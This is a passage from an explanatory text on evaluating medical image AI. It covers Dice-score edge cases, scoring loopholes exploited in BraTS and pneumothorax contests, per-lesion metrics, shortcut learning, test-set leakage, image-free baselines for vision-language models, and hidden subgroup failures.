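Doctors who plan radiotherapy or check whether a tumour is shrinking need to know its outline, as well as whether it is there. Outlining software labels every pixel of an X-ray, or every voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) of a three-dimensional scan. Accuracy is even less useful for this task than for screening, because nearly all of each image is background. Abedalla (2021), in *Chest X-ray pneumothorax segmentation using U-Net with EfficientNet and ResNet architectures*, tested four networks that outline pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. The networks labelled about 99.8% of pixels correctly but found only 51–58% of the pixels that belonged to a pneumothorax.

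Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022), in *Towards a guideline for evaluation metrics in medical image segmentation*, therefore recommend the Dice score as the main metric, since it gives no credit for background:

Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (voxels in the expert's outline + voxels in the system's outline)

If the expert marks 4 voxels, the system marks 6, and 3 voxels are marked by both, the Dice score is 6/10, or 0.6. The Dice score is the F1 score calculated over voxels instead of patients.

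The first of the formula's two weaknesses concerns scans with nothing to outline. If the expert and the system both mark nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the expert marks nothing and the system marks something, the score is 0, whether the system marked one voxel or half the brain.

The second problem is that large lesions affect the Dice score much more than small ones. Suppose a patient has one tumour of 1,000 voxels and three of 10 voxels each. A system that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the other three scores 2,000/2,030, or 0.985. Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues (2025) show a similar case in *Learning to Look Closer*, where an outline of a real brain scan captures only 3 of 16 metastases but still has a nearly perfect Dice score. Müller and colleagues also warn that well-outlined large regions can hide missed small ones, though they keep Dice as the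 main metric.

### Blank outlines in a pneumothorax contest

Anyone who averages Dice scores over many scans has to decide how to score empty scans. Some software gives a correct blank outline 0, which penalises a correct answer. If empty scans are left out of the average, false marks on healthy people's scans don't lower the score. Contest organisers have often given a correct blank outline a perfect 1 instead.

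In 2019 SIIM, a society for medical imaging informatics, and the American College of Radiology ran a contest to find and outline pneumothorax on chest X-rays. Of the 1,475 teams that entered, 352 submitted results in the final phase. According to Abedalla, the score was the mean Dice over all images, and a blank outline scored 1 on an image without a pneumothorax. Of the 12,047 training images, 22% showed a pneumothorax.

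An entry that never marks anything therefore scores the share of images without a pneumothorax. In *A Hybrid VDV Model for Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax*, Iqbal, Shaukat and colleagues (2020) count 1,082 such images among the 1,372 in the first-stage test set, so a blank entry would have scored 0.789. A review, *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020), gives a score of 0.882 for a strong combination of networks on the first-stage images.

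The networks did better than the gap of 0.093 suggests, because a blank entry scores 0 on all 290 images that have something to outline. The networks must have averaged 0.44 on those images if they left every healthy image blank, or 0.63 if they put false marks on 5% of the healthy images. The contest score is the same in both cases, although the second system outlines much better and the first raises fewer false alarms.

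Weaker systems could easily score below the blank entry. Abedalla lists a published method that scored 0.760 on the official test set. Blank outlines would have beaten that score unless pneumothoraces were more common in that set than in the first-stage images. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, scoring below a system that does nothing doesn't prove a lack of skill.

Healthy images carried so much weight that avoiding false marks on them was an efficient way to raise the score. Țimbuș, Miclea and Lemnaru raised their mean Dice by 0.13 by adding two steps to an outlining network: an initial check for whether the image showed a pneumothorax, and a final step that removed marks of implausible size. Much of such a gain can reflect real improvement, since recognising a healthy lung is useful.

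Removing marks by size is more questionable. Abedalla tried several cut-offs for deleting small predicted regions and kept the ones that scored best on a validation set. For one network, deleting every region of up to 2,048 pixels raised the overlap score from 0.754 to 0.797. The images were 512 pixels square, so this cut-off is 0.78% of the image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the median expert outline in this collection covers 0.8%, so the best-scoring cut-off deleted marks up to almost the size of a typical pneumothorax.

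### The BraTS exploit

The Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS) is a yearly contest in outlining brain tumours on MRI scans. In 2020 it scored outlines of three overlapping regions: the whole tumour, its core, and the "enhancing" part, which looks brighter after an injection of contrast dye. Some tumours have no enhancing part, so the expert's outline of that region is empty.

On scans with no enhancing tumour, the organisers gave a blank outline a Dice of 1 and an outline with even one false voxel a Dice of 0. They did the same with a second metric, HD95, which measures how far apart the two boundaries are, ignoring the worst 5% of points. A blank outline got the ideal distance of 0, and one with any false voxels got 373.13, far worse than almost any real outline. The organisers then ranked all teams on each scan, for each region and metric, and averaged the ranks. Every team therefore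 tied for either first or last place for that region on these scans.

Isensee, Jäger and colleagues won the contest in 2020 with the system described in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*. They explained the scoring rule in their paper and wrote that it "can be exploited". If their system predicted an enhancing tumour smaller than a certain volume, they relabelled its voxels as necrosis, or dead tissue. Necrosis also belongs to the tumour core, so the change didn't lower their score for that region. They chose the volume cut-off on the training scans, once to maximise the mean Dice and once to get the best rank in their own copy of the contest's ranking, and used whichever gave the better result.

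Deletion pays surprisingly often. Let *q* be the chance that the expert's outline is empty, and *D* the Dice score that the system can expect if the small tumour is real. Keeping the tumour scores 0 with probability *q* and *D* otherwise, for an average of (1 − *q*)*D*. Deleting it scores 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, for an average of *q*. Deletion is better when *q* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or:

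*q* > *D* / (1 + *D*)

| Expected Dice if the tumour is real | Deletion pays if the chance of an empty reference is above | So it can pay when the chance of a real tumour is as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 47.4% | 52.6% |

For example, suppose a system finds a small enhancing tumour on each of 100 scans, 60 of the tumours are real, and it would outline the real ones with a Dice of 0.6. Keeping them all scores 36 points. Deleting them all scores 40, although it erases 60 real tumours to remove 40 false ones. The share of false tumours at which deleting breaks even is always below 50% unless the outlines are perfect, because a correct blank gets full marks and a correctly detected tumour gets only partial marks. The worse a system is at outlining small tumours, the more it gains by deleting them.

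The result is similar under ranking, where a team that would otherwise place in the middle on a scan gains by deleting whenever *q* is above about one third.

In one of the validation scans that Isensee and colleagues illustrate, the score for the enhancing tumour was 0. They checked and found that their network had detected the tumour but the deletion step had removed it. They advise against using the step in a clinic, where detecting a small enhancing tumour could be critical.

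It isn't clear how much the exploit contributed to the win, because all the results in the paper include the deletion step and the team had also changed how it trained the network. The step is partly justified, since small predicted tumours are more likely to be false. It is still a loophole because it leads the system to report no enhancing tumour in cases where one is probably there.

The rule also distorted the averages on the public leaderboard. With 125 validation scans, changing one scan's HD95 from 373.13 to 0 lowers the mean by about 3 millimetres. The winning entry's mean for enhancing tumours was 23.5, although 90% of its values were below 11.4. A few scans with the worst possible value would account for most of that mean.

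### Partial credit on empty scans

The exploit depends on the jump from 1 to 0 at the first false voxel. Hartmann, Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *MISM*, propose a graded score instead. Their metric is the ordinary Dice score when the expert has marked something. When the expert's outline is empty, it becomes a weighted specificity:

score = α × correct background / (α × correct background + (1 − α) × false marks)

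They suggest an α of 0.1. In an image of 60,000 pixels with nothing to find, a system that falsely marks 5,000 of them has an ordinary specificity of 0.92, which they consider too high. Their weighted specificity for the same result is 0.55.

This removes nearly all of the reward for deletion. A false tumour of 50 pixels in the same image scores 0.993, so deleting it raises the score by less than 0.01. If the expected Dice is 0.6 when a tumour is present, deletion raises the expected score only if the chance that the image is empty exceeds 98.8%.

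The same arithmetic creates the opposite loophole. A system now raises its expected score by marking any spot of that size with more than a 1.2% chance of being a tumour, and one that marked a false tumour of that size on every healthy image would still score 0.993 on each. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that α should be lower. At 0.01, the false tumour scores 0.92, and marking a spot raises the expected score only if its chance of being a tumour is above about 11%. So α works much like the risk threshold in net benefit, but it is harder to interpret because its effect also depends on how much background the image contains.

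TrackRAD 2025, a contest in tracking tumours from frame to frame during radiotherapy, had a different problem with blank outlines. In *Notes on empty predicted masks* (2025), the organiser tom-julius announced that a system would get a Dice of 0 and a distance error as large as the image if it produced no outline on a frame where the experts had one. He called these values "very bad", recommended repeating the last non-empty outline, and included the code to do it.

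Repeating the last outline is a reasonable guess, since a tumour usually moves little from one frame to the next. But it also earns points for a system that has lost the tumour, because the score doesn't distinguish an outline based on the current frame from a copy of an old one. During treatment, a blank could be a useful signal to pause the beam. A participant asked for scores on individual test frames to see whether his system got worse over time, but tom-julius was reluctant because such detail could encourage overfitting, and suggested using the public labelled data for that instead.

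### Scoring each lesion

BraTS changed its metrics in 2023. In their announcement, the organisers Saluja, Rudie and Baid said that the earlier metrics were biased towards large lesions, and that in clinical practice finding small ones matters just as much. They did not mention the deletion of small enhancing tumours. The new procedure works as follows:

1. The scoring program temporarily thickens the expert's outlines, so that fragments close to a lesion count as part of it. The outlines used to calculate Dice stay the same.
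2. It splits the system's outline into connected pieces and matches them with the expert's lesions.
3. It calculates Dice and HD95 separately for each lesion.
4. Each missed lesion and each false one gets a Dice of 0 and an HD95 of 374.
5. It averages over all of these lesions to get the patient's score.

Lesions in the expert's outline didn't count if they were smaller than 50 voxels for most types of tumour, or 2 voxels for metastases, which can be tiny.

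In the earlier example of one large tumour and three small ones, a system that finds only the large one would now score 0.25 instead of 0.985, if the small tumours are above the minimum size. The revision therefore fixes the problem it was designed for, but it still rewards deleting tumours that are probably real.

Suppose a system has outlined *n* other lesions with an average Dice of *m*, and is unsure about one more spot, which would score *d* if it were real. Marking the spot when it is false adds a zero to the average, which costs *m*/(*n* + 1). Deleting it when it is real forfeits *d*/(*n* + 1). If *q* is the chance that the spot is false, deletion improves the expected score when:

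*q* > *d* / (*d* + *m*)

With a *d* of 0.6 and an *m* of 0.8, the break-even point is 43%, compared with 37.5% under the old rule. If the spot is hard to outline, so that *d* is only 0.3, and the other lesions average 0.9, it falls to 25%. If the spot is the only candidate on the scan, a correct blank still scores 1 and the break-even point is unchanged. The new rule also extends the incentive to scans with several lesions, where a small false spot used to make almost no difference to the Dice score. The distance metric penalises a missed lesion and a false one equally, so its break-even point is close to 50%.

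The minimum size also favours systems that leave small spots unmarked. When a participant asked about it, Saluja explained that the scoring would penalise a false lesion of any volume but ignore a correct mark on a real lesion below 50 voxels. Marking a spot that small therefore can't raise a system's score, however confident the prediction. Saluja justified the minimum by saying that, for tumours other than metastases, specks of this size aren't part of the disease.

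In *Every Component Counts*, Jaus, Seibold and colleagues criticise the cut-offs because experts have to choose them afresh for every task, which makes results hard to compare. They also object to the matching rule, under which one shared voxel is enough for a match and a single piece can match two lesions at once. Suppose two lesions of 100 voxels each lie close together, and a system outlines both perfectly but joins them with a bridge of 10 voxels. The ordinary Dice score is 0.98. Under this matching rule, the program compares the whole 210-voxel piece with each lesion and gives each a Dice of 0.65, which is more than a third lower.

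### Further rules and a software bug

In 2024 BraTS revised the procedure again. The scoring program also thickened the system's outlines, to avoid penalising sensitive systems for small false marks. The organisers set new minimum sizes, such as 10 cubic millimetres for enhancing tumour in treated gliomas, and said that ignoring smaller lesions would protect teams from human errors in the expert outlines. They also added rules for merging lesions connected by another type of tissue. A participant soon reported an example in which the program seemed to merge two such pieces but not a third.

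For one task, outlining meningiomas for radiotherapy, the organisers stopped counting false lesions and penalised only missed ones. This reverses the incentive, so that systems can now gain by adding guesses. If a patient has two tumours and a system outlines one with a Dice of 0.8 but misses the other, it scores 0.40. If it then adds 20 separate guesses, one of which overlaps the missed tumour with a Dice of 0.3, its score rises to 0.55, because the other 19 guesses are not penalised. Under the 2023 rule, the same outline would score 0.05. The incentive may do little harm if the patients are known to have a tumour and a doctor corrects every outline before treatment, but the score no longer reflects how much the doctor has to correct.

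Software can also mishandle special cases. In *Instance-based Evaluation of Dice and F1 Score*, AWinder (2024), a participant in the ISLES 2024 contest to outline brain damage caused by strokes, noted that one entry had a Dice of 0.87 on one scan and exactly 0 on another. His example is a row of five voxels in which the expert marks the second and fourth. A system that marks the second, third and fourth has an ordinary Dice of 0.80, but the contest's software appeared to give it 0. A system that marks everything except the third makes more mistakes and has an ordinary Dice of 0.67, and the software seemed to give it the full 0.67.

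The organiser replied that the contest used the ordinary Dice score for the whole scan. AWinder answered that his own calculations didn't match the software's. Two days later ezequieldlrosa (2024), in *Update on Dice calculation in edge cases*, confirmed the bug. The software had a rule for scans on which no lesion matched. The rule was meant for the lesion-by-lesion scores, but the software also applied it to the ordinary Dice score. In AWinder's first example, the single three-voxel piece overlaps each one-voxel lesion by only a third, less than the 50% needed for a match, so the rule replaced a good score with 0.

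The bug mostly affected entries that already scored poorly. Correcting it lowered the mean Dice of the organisers' own sample system only from 0.5593 to 0.5592, so a test on that system alone would probably not have revealed it.

### Dividing the scan into regions

Jaus and colleagues propose CC-Metrics (CC for "connected component"), a lesion-by-lesion method without minimum sizes or matching rules. It assigns every voxel in the scan to the nearest lesion in the expert's outline, which divides the scan into one region per lesion. It then calculates the Dice score within each region and averages the results, so every lesion counts equally.

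They tested the method on whole-body cancer scans with an average of 10 metastases per patient. The best of four networks had an ordinary Dice of 0.675 but a CC-Dice of only 0.474. Among the other three, one network scored higher than another on ordinary Dice (0.416 against 0.335) but lower on CC-Dice (0.280 against 0.305). On head and neck scans, with about two tumours per patient, the two scores were almost identical.

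The method and the BraTS rules treat false marks very differently. The table compares the two for a patient with one tumour of 1,000 voxels and two of 60 voxels each. All the false marks lie in the large tumour's region but don't touch it or each other.

| System's outline | Ordinary Dice | BraTS 2023 | Only misses penalised | CC-Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumour only | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
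| All three tumours, plus ten false specks of 5 voxels | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.99 |
| All three tumours, plus one false tumour of 1,000 voxels | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.89 |

The BraTS 2023 rule ranks the system with ten specks below the one that misses two of the three tumours. It also scores one huge false tumour better than ten specks, because it counts false marks regardless of size. CC-Dice does the opposite, and the specks barely affect its score.

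The penalty for a false mark under CC-Dice depends on the size of the nearest real lesion. For example, a system might outline five tumours perfectly and also detect a doubtful spot of 50 voxels, which would score 0.6 if real. If the nearest tumour has 1,000 voxels, marking the spot raises the expected score when the chance that it is real is above about 5%. If the nearest tumour has only 50 voxels, the chance has to be above 40%. There is no obvious medical reason why a doubtful spot should need so much less evidence when it lies near a large tumour.

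CC-Metrics also doesn't solve the problem of empty scans. If the expert outlined no lesions, there are no regions to average over, so the score is undefined even when the system marks a lesion. Anyone who uses it on healthy patients needs a separate rule for scoring their scans.

### Training on the new score

Bouteille and colleagues tested training a network on a score of this kind. During training, a network adjusts itself to reduce a "loss", a number that is high when its outlines are poor. The researchers gave equal weight to a standard loss, based partly on ordinary Dice, and the CC-Metrics version of the same loss. They compared this combination with the standard loss alone on five collections of brain scans, using the same software as the 2020 BraTS winners. In the table, sensitivity and precision are calculated per lesion, and one shared voxel counts as a hit.

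| Collection | Sensitivity, standard → new | Precision, standard → new | CC-Dice, standard → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacunes (small cavities) | 0.32 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.20 |
| Microbleeds | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.37 → 0.39 |
| Metastases | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| White matter damage | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.46 → 0.45 |
| Gliomas (BraTS 2020) | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.77 → 0.05 | 0.42 → 0.44 |

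Sensitivity rose in four of the five collections. For metastases, the clearest gain was among the smallest quarter, from 0.38 to 0.51. Many of the other changes are small compared with the variation between test runs, particularly for lacunes, whose collection has only 40 scans.

On the gliomas, precision fell so far that about 19 of every 20 marks were false, yet CC-Dice improved and ordinary Dice stayed at 0.917. Bouteille and colleagues attribute this to the way experts outlined the scans. A glioma often appears in the outlines as one large mass with a few stray specks nearby, left over from the labelling. CC-Metrics counts each speck as a full lesion, so missing one lowers the score sharply, while adding false specks in the large tumour's region barely lowers it. Scattering small marks around the tumour could therefore raise the network's score.

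The rise in sensitivity on these scans is also less impressive than it looks. Most of it came from the smallest three-quarters of the pieces, and some of those were probably labelling errors rather than tumour.

Bouteille and colleagues argue that extra false alarms may be the less harmful error in a clinic, because a radiologist can check and dismiss them. That is plausible for the metastases, where precision barely changed, but much less so for the gliomas, where a radiologist would have to dismiss about 19 marks for each correct one. Neither version of the Dice score showed this problem. It was visible because the researchers also reported precision and the lesion-level F1 score, which fell from 0.49 to 0.08.

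## High scores that do not come from the disease

A poor system can score well even on a metric with a sound formula if it can use a shortcut to get the right answers. A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the disease in the training and test images but is not a sign of it, such as the style of lettering that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A system that uses a shortcut responds to its input, so it beats constant and random answers even on a chance-corrected score.

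### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The team scored a simple baseline that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.861, because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without it.

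A neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because it includes many pairs of patients from different hospitals, and recognising the hospital is usually enough to rank those pairs correctly. A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, the first network reached 0.815.

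Some early COVID-19 detectors could use an even easier shortcut. Their developers took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, so a network could score well just by telling the collections apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a detector the same way, taking positive images from a set of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from a set of 112,120 NIH X-rays.

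DeGrave and colleagues measured an ROC area of 0.992 for the detector on new images from the same collections, but 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. The detector thus lost about half its advantage over the chance level of 0.5. They also tested a second detector, trained on the Spanish images, and its ROC area fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first set. This drop was more surprising because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

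The team then looked for the features behind these scores. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. When the team swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from over 99.9% to 98.7%, so the network was also using other features.

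Testing at a new hospital exposed these detectors' reliance on shortcuts, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back views, compared with 4.7% of the others. Flagging every front-to-back view as COVID-19 would give an ROC area of 0.77 there without using any information about the lungs. In the first set, 26% of the COVID-19 images and 40% of the others were front-to-back views, so a detector that had learned this shortcut from the Spanish images would have scored worse for using it. If both sets had shown the same pattern, the shortcut would have raised the score on the new test too.

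These detectors probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Detecting the treatment

Shortcuts can occur even when all the images come from one hospital. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax in the NIH X-rays. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. A drain was visible in 80% of the test images with a pneumothorax.

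The network's overall ROC area was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Precision was 90% with a drain and 60% without. The network therefore did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and was more likely to miss untreated cases, which can be life-threatening.

A radiologist found the problem by looking through the network's errors and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Testing at another hospital might not have revealed it, since doctors there use chest drains too.

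### Leaked images and file properties

Test images can also overlap with the training data. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined public collections of brain MRI scans used to test tumour detectors. In the most widely used collection, 28.8% of the official test images were nearly identical to an image in the training set. Other images can still be very similar if they come from the same patient, and 95.5% of the test images that the team could trace came from a patient who also appeared in the training set.

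A common method for finding duplicates compares short digital fingerprints of images. In a collection of chest X-rays that had no duplicates, it flagged 93% of the test images, because X-rays of the same body part look so alike. The team had to compare the images pixel by pixel instead.

Removing the twins changed the average of sensitivity and specificity by only 0.009 across nine types of network. The leak may still have inflated the original scores, because most of the remaining images shared patients with the training set. Another problem was that the collection's creators had merged several sources with different proportions of tumours. A classifier that saw only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, scored 0.959, about the same as some of the networks.

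The networks received only resized pixels, so they had no access to the file size. The 0.959 therefore shows how well the source predicts the answer, but does not prove that the networks used it. They may have detected the source from subtler traces, such as blurring from earlier resizing.

In the study of children's pneumonia X-rays described earlier, Vangala and colleagues tried the same kind of classifier. It scored 0.992 when they trained and tested it on different parts of the training set, but 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than chance. The official split closes this loophole, perhaps by accident, but researchers who pool all the images and divide them again at random would reopen it.

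### Removing the image

The file-property classifier is an example of a partial-input baseline. An evaluator withholds the part of the input that the task is supposed to require and measures the score without it. Such baselines are especially useful for medical image questions, where a model receives an image, a written question and often a list of possible answers. If the model scores nearly as well without the image, the test is a poor measure of its ability to read images.

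The next table gives results from three studies. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on diagnostic questions in two benchmarks named after medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) covers small models on questions with four options, and *PathoJev* (2026) covers two models built for images of tissue samples.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
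|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | NEJM | 66.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Four-option questions | 53.9% | 36.5% |
| PathoJev-27B | PathVQA | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| PathoJev-9B | PathVQA | 94.6% | 62.1% |

A high score without the image isn't always suspicious, because the JAMA and NEJM questions include a short case history, and a good doctor could sometimes make the diagnosis from that alone. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Guessing would get 20% of these right. GPT-5 got 37.7% right without the image, so it kept about 38% of the advantage over chance that it had with the image.

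Much of that advantage seems to have come from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong answers were easier to rule out. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models also beat chance on medical exam questions even when they saw only the options. They generally did better without the image than without the question.

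In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks and found that, on average, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. That figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the models worked out from the text. A model that scores 60% with images on a four-option test would keep about 42% of that accuracy by guessing at random without them.

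Asadi and colleagues' other experiment avoids this difficulty. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions, but not the images, from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying language model was a year older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. It must have learned patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote the questions and options.

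A text-only model is also a useful comparison when the questions have yes-or-no answers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a 2026 study, answering "No" to every question scored 52.0% and a text-only model scored 55.3%. The three image-reading models that beat it ranged from 58.2% to 68.8%, so the weakest of them was only 2.9 percentage points better than a model that never saw the image.

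Some benchmarks are harder to score well on without the image. On *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, scores fell close to chance when the image was removed. Without the image, the medical model MedGemma-4B chose "no pathology seen" almost every time. This gave it very high accuracy on normal scans and very low accuracy on abnormal ones, so evaluators need to report the two accuracies separately.

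### Captions that reveal the size of a lesion

Text can reveal the answer in outlining tasks too. Some recent systems receive a short caption with the image, such as "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, found that in public colonoscopy and breast ultrasound tests, a program had chosen the size word by measuring the expert's outline. It wrote "small" if the outline covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" up to 30%, and "large" above that. The system therefore received information from the same outline that evaluators used to score it.

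When one published system, MedCLIPSeg, was given an empty caption, its Dice score fell by 9 to 25 points out of 100, depending on the test set. When parts of the caption were restored one at a time, the words for the lesion's size or extent alone recovered 84–98% of the loss on colonoscopy images and chest X-rays. The rest of the description hardly mattered, and MedCLIPSeg outlined a polyp just as well when the caption called it a rock.

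The chest X-ray captions leaked information less directly because human annotators had written them. They still revealed roughly how much to outline, since they listed the affected parts of the lungs. On breast ultrasound, nearly half the captions also included the diagnosis, and this accounted for part of the benefit.

A doctor could type "small polyp", so a system that follows such an instruction isn't useless. But the doctor's description would be an estimate, and often nobody records one. Nataraj and colleagues built a system that estimates the size from the image instead. It scored 74.6 on colonoscopy, compared with the published score of 77.2. Systems trained with the full captions also did worse than others when given only the image.

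The researchers also propose a partial-input baseline that predicts the lesion's area from the caption alone, without an outlining system. On six of the seven test sets, the captions explained 54–77% of the variation in area. With this baseline, the benchmark's creators could have seen the problem before anyone trained a model on the benchmark.

### What a low score without the image leaves open

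A test can contain textual clues even if a model scores low without the image, because another model may be better at finding them. The two PathoJev models score almost the same on PathVQA with images, but without them the smaller one drops to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%. Someone who tested only the smaller model would greatly overestimate how much the questions depend on the images.

Scores also depend on how evaluators ask. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. GPT-4o got only 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without images, far below chance, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is sensible, but it means the score doesn't measure how many clues the text contains.

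Even if the text contains no clues, a model may rely on the wrong parts of the image. The COVID-19 detectors had only the X-ray as input, so they would have scored no better than chance on blank images. Yet part of what they used was the letters at the X-ray's edge. To learn what a model uses in an image, evaluators have to change the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as evidence that GPT-5 relies on memorised links between images and answers. The new images must still have changed many of its answers, since it could not have reached 51.7% by ignoring them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

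*PathoJev* describes a better-controlled test built from pairs of patients, in which the same statement is true of one patient and false of the other. A text-only model scored 0.511 on these pairs, where 0.5 is chance, and both PathoJev models scored about 0.73. The larger model was better at answering questions without images, but that did not help it here. The test prevents models from scoring well by using the text alone, but they could still tell the two images apart by a feature unrelated to the disease, such as the colour of a laboratory's stain.

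### A failing subgroup

The chest-drain case also shows how a high overall score can hide poor results for some patients. For example, a system could be right for 95% of 1,000 patients but for only 60% of the 100 patients in one group.

| | Patients | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 890 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

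The small group has 80% of the errors. An update that fixed nine errors in the large group but added eight in the small one would raise overall accuracy to 95.1% and lower the small group's accuracy to 52%.

Real gaps are often smaller but still important. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a hip-fracture detector with an ROC area of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%. For subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the cases, its sensitivity was 90.0%. Doctors are most likely to want help with these fractures. The test set included only 38 of them, so the 90.0% figure is fairly uncertain.

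Evaluators can compare results by age, sex or hospital if those details were recorded. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such comparisons miss unrecorded differences in the images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for these differences: a specialist can label likely subgroups in advance, a specialist can look for patterns in the errors, or software can cluster similar images.

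They tried the third method on the pneumothorax images by comparing two clusters. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors and 84% of those in the cluster with few, so a person who looked at both would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method failed to separate the known subgroups. Clustering relies on the features the network has learned, and training tends to make a network discard details that don't help with its task, so a subgroup that differs only in those details may not form a cluster.

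### Levelling down

Once evaluators have found a failing subgroup, an obvious fix is to require equal performance for every group. This creates a loophole known as levelling down, in which a developer closes the gap by making the system worse for the patients it serves well. In the example above, the developer could add random errors for the other 900 patients until their accuracy was also 60%. The gap would fall from 38.9 percentage points to zero, but 350 more patients would get a wrong answer and nobody in the small group would benefit.

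Trivial baselines also do very well on this requirement, since flagging everyone gives every group the same sensitivity and the same specificity.

Training can cause levelling down without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains the system to minimise this score:

overall error + λ × gap between the groups

The number λ sets how much the gap matters. Lowering the large group's accuracy by one point narrows the gap by one point and adds 0.9 points to the overall error, because that group contains 90% of the patients. The change therefore improves the score whenever λ is above 0.9. Raising the small group's accuracy would improve it more, since that reduces both the error and the gap, but it may require images the developer doesn't have.

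The pneumothorax detector could be made "fair" in the same way. Adding noise to its scores for patients with drains could lower their ROC area from 0.94 to 0.77, the same as for patients without drains. The untreated patients would be in as much danger as before. Closing the gap between the two groups is therefore a poor target on its own, but the gap is still worth reporting because it shows where the system needs work.

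One alternative is to set a minimum for each group. If every group must reach 85% accuracy, both the original system and the levelled-down one fail, and a developer can pass only by improving results for the small group. As with the paired targets described earlier, sensitivity and specificity each need a minimum, or a developer could pass by flagging everyone in the weaker group. A developer could also let accuracy for the large group fall from 98.9% to 85% and still pass, but reporting overall accuracy alongside the minimums would reveal the drop.

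Another option is to score a system by its performance on its worst group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes GroupDRO as the standard method of training for worst-group performance. Levelling down leaves the worst-group score unchanged at 60%, so evaluators need the overall accuracy to choose between the two systems.

Minimums and worst-group scores are unreliable when groups are small. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 20 groups, and the test set has 20 patients from each. There is a 59% chance that at least one group will show an accuracy of 75% or less. Larger samples reduce this problem, but they are hardest to get for rare groups.

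Both approaches also depend on knowing which groups to check. Minimum rates by age and sex would not have specifically protected patients with an untreated pneumothorax, because the NIH data didn't record who had a drain. A radiologist had to add those labels to the test images by hand.

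## Written answers: normal reports, refusals and abstentions

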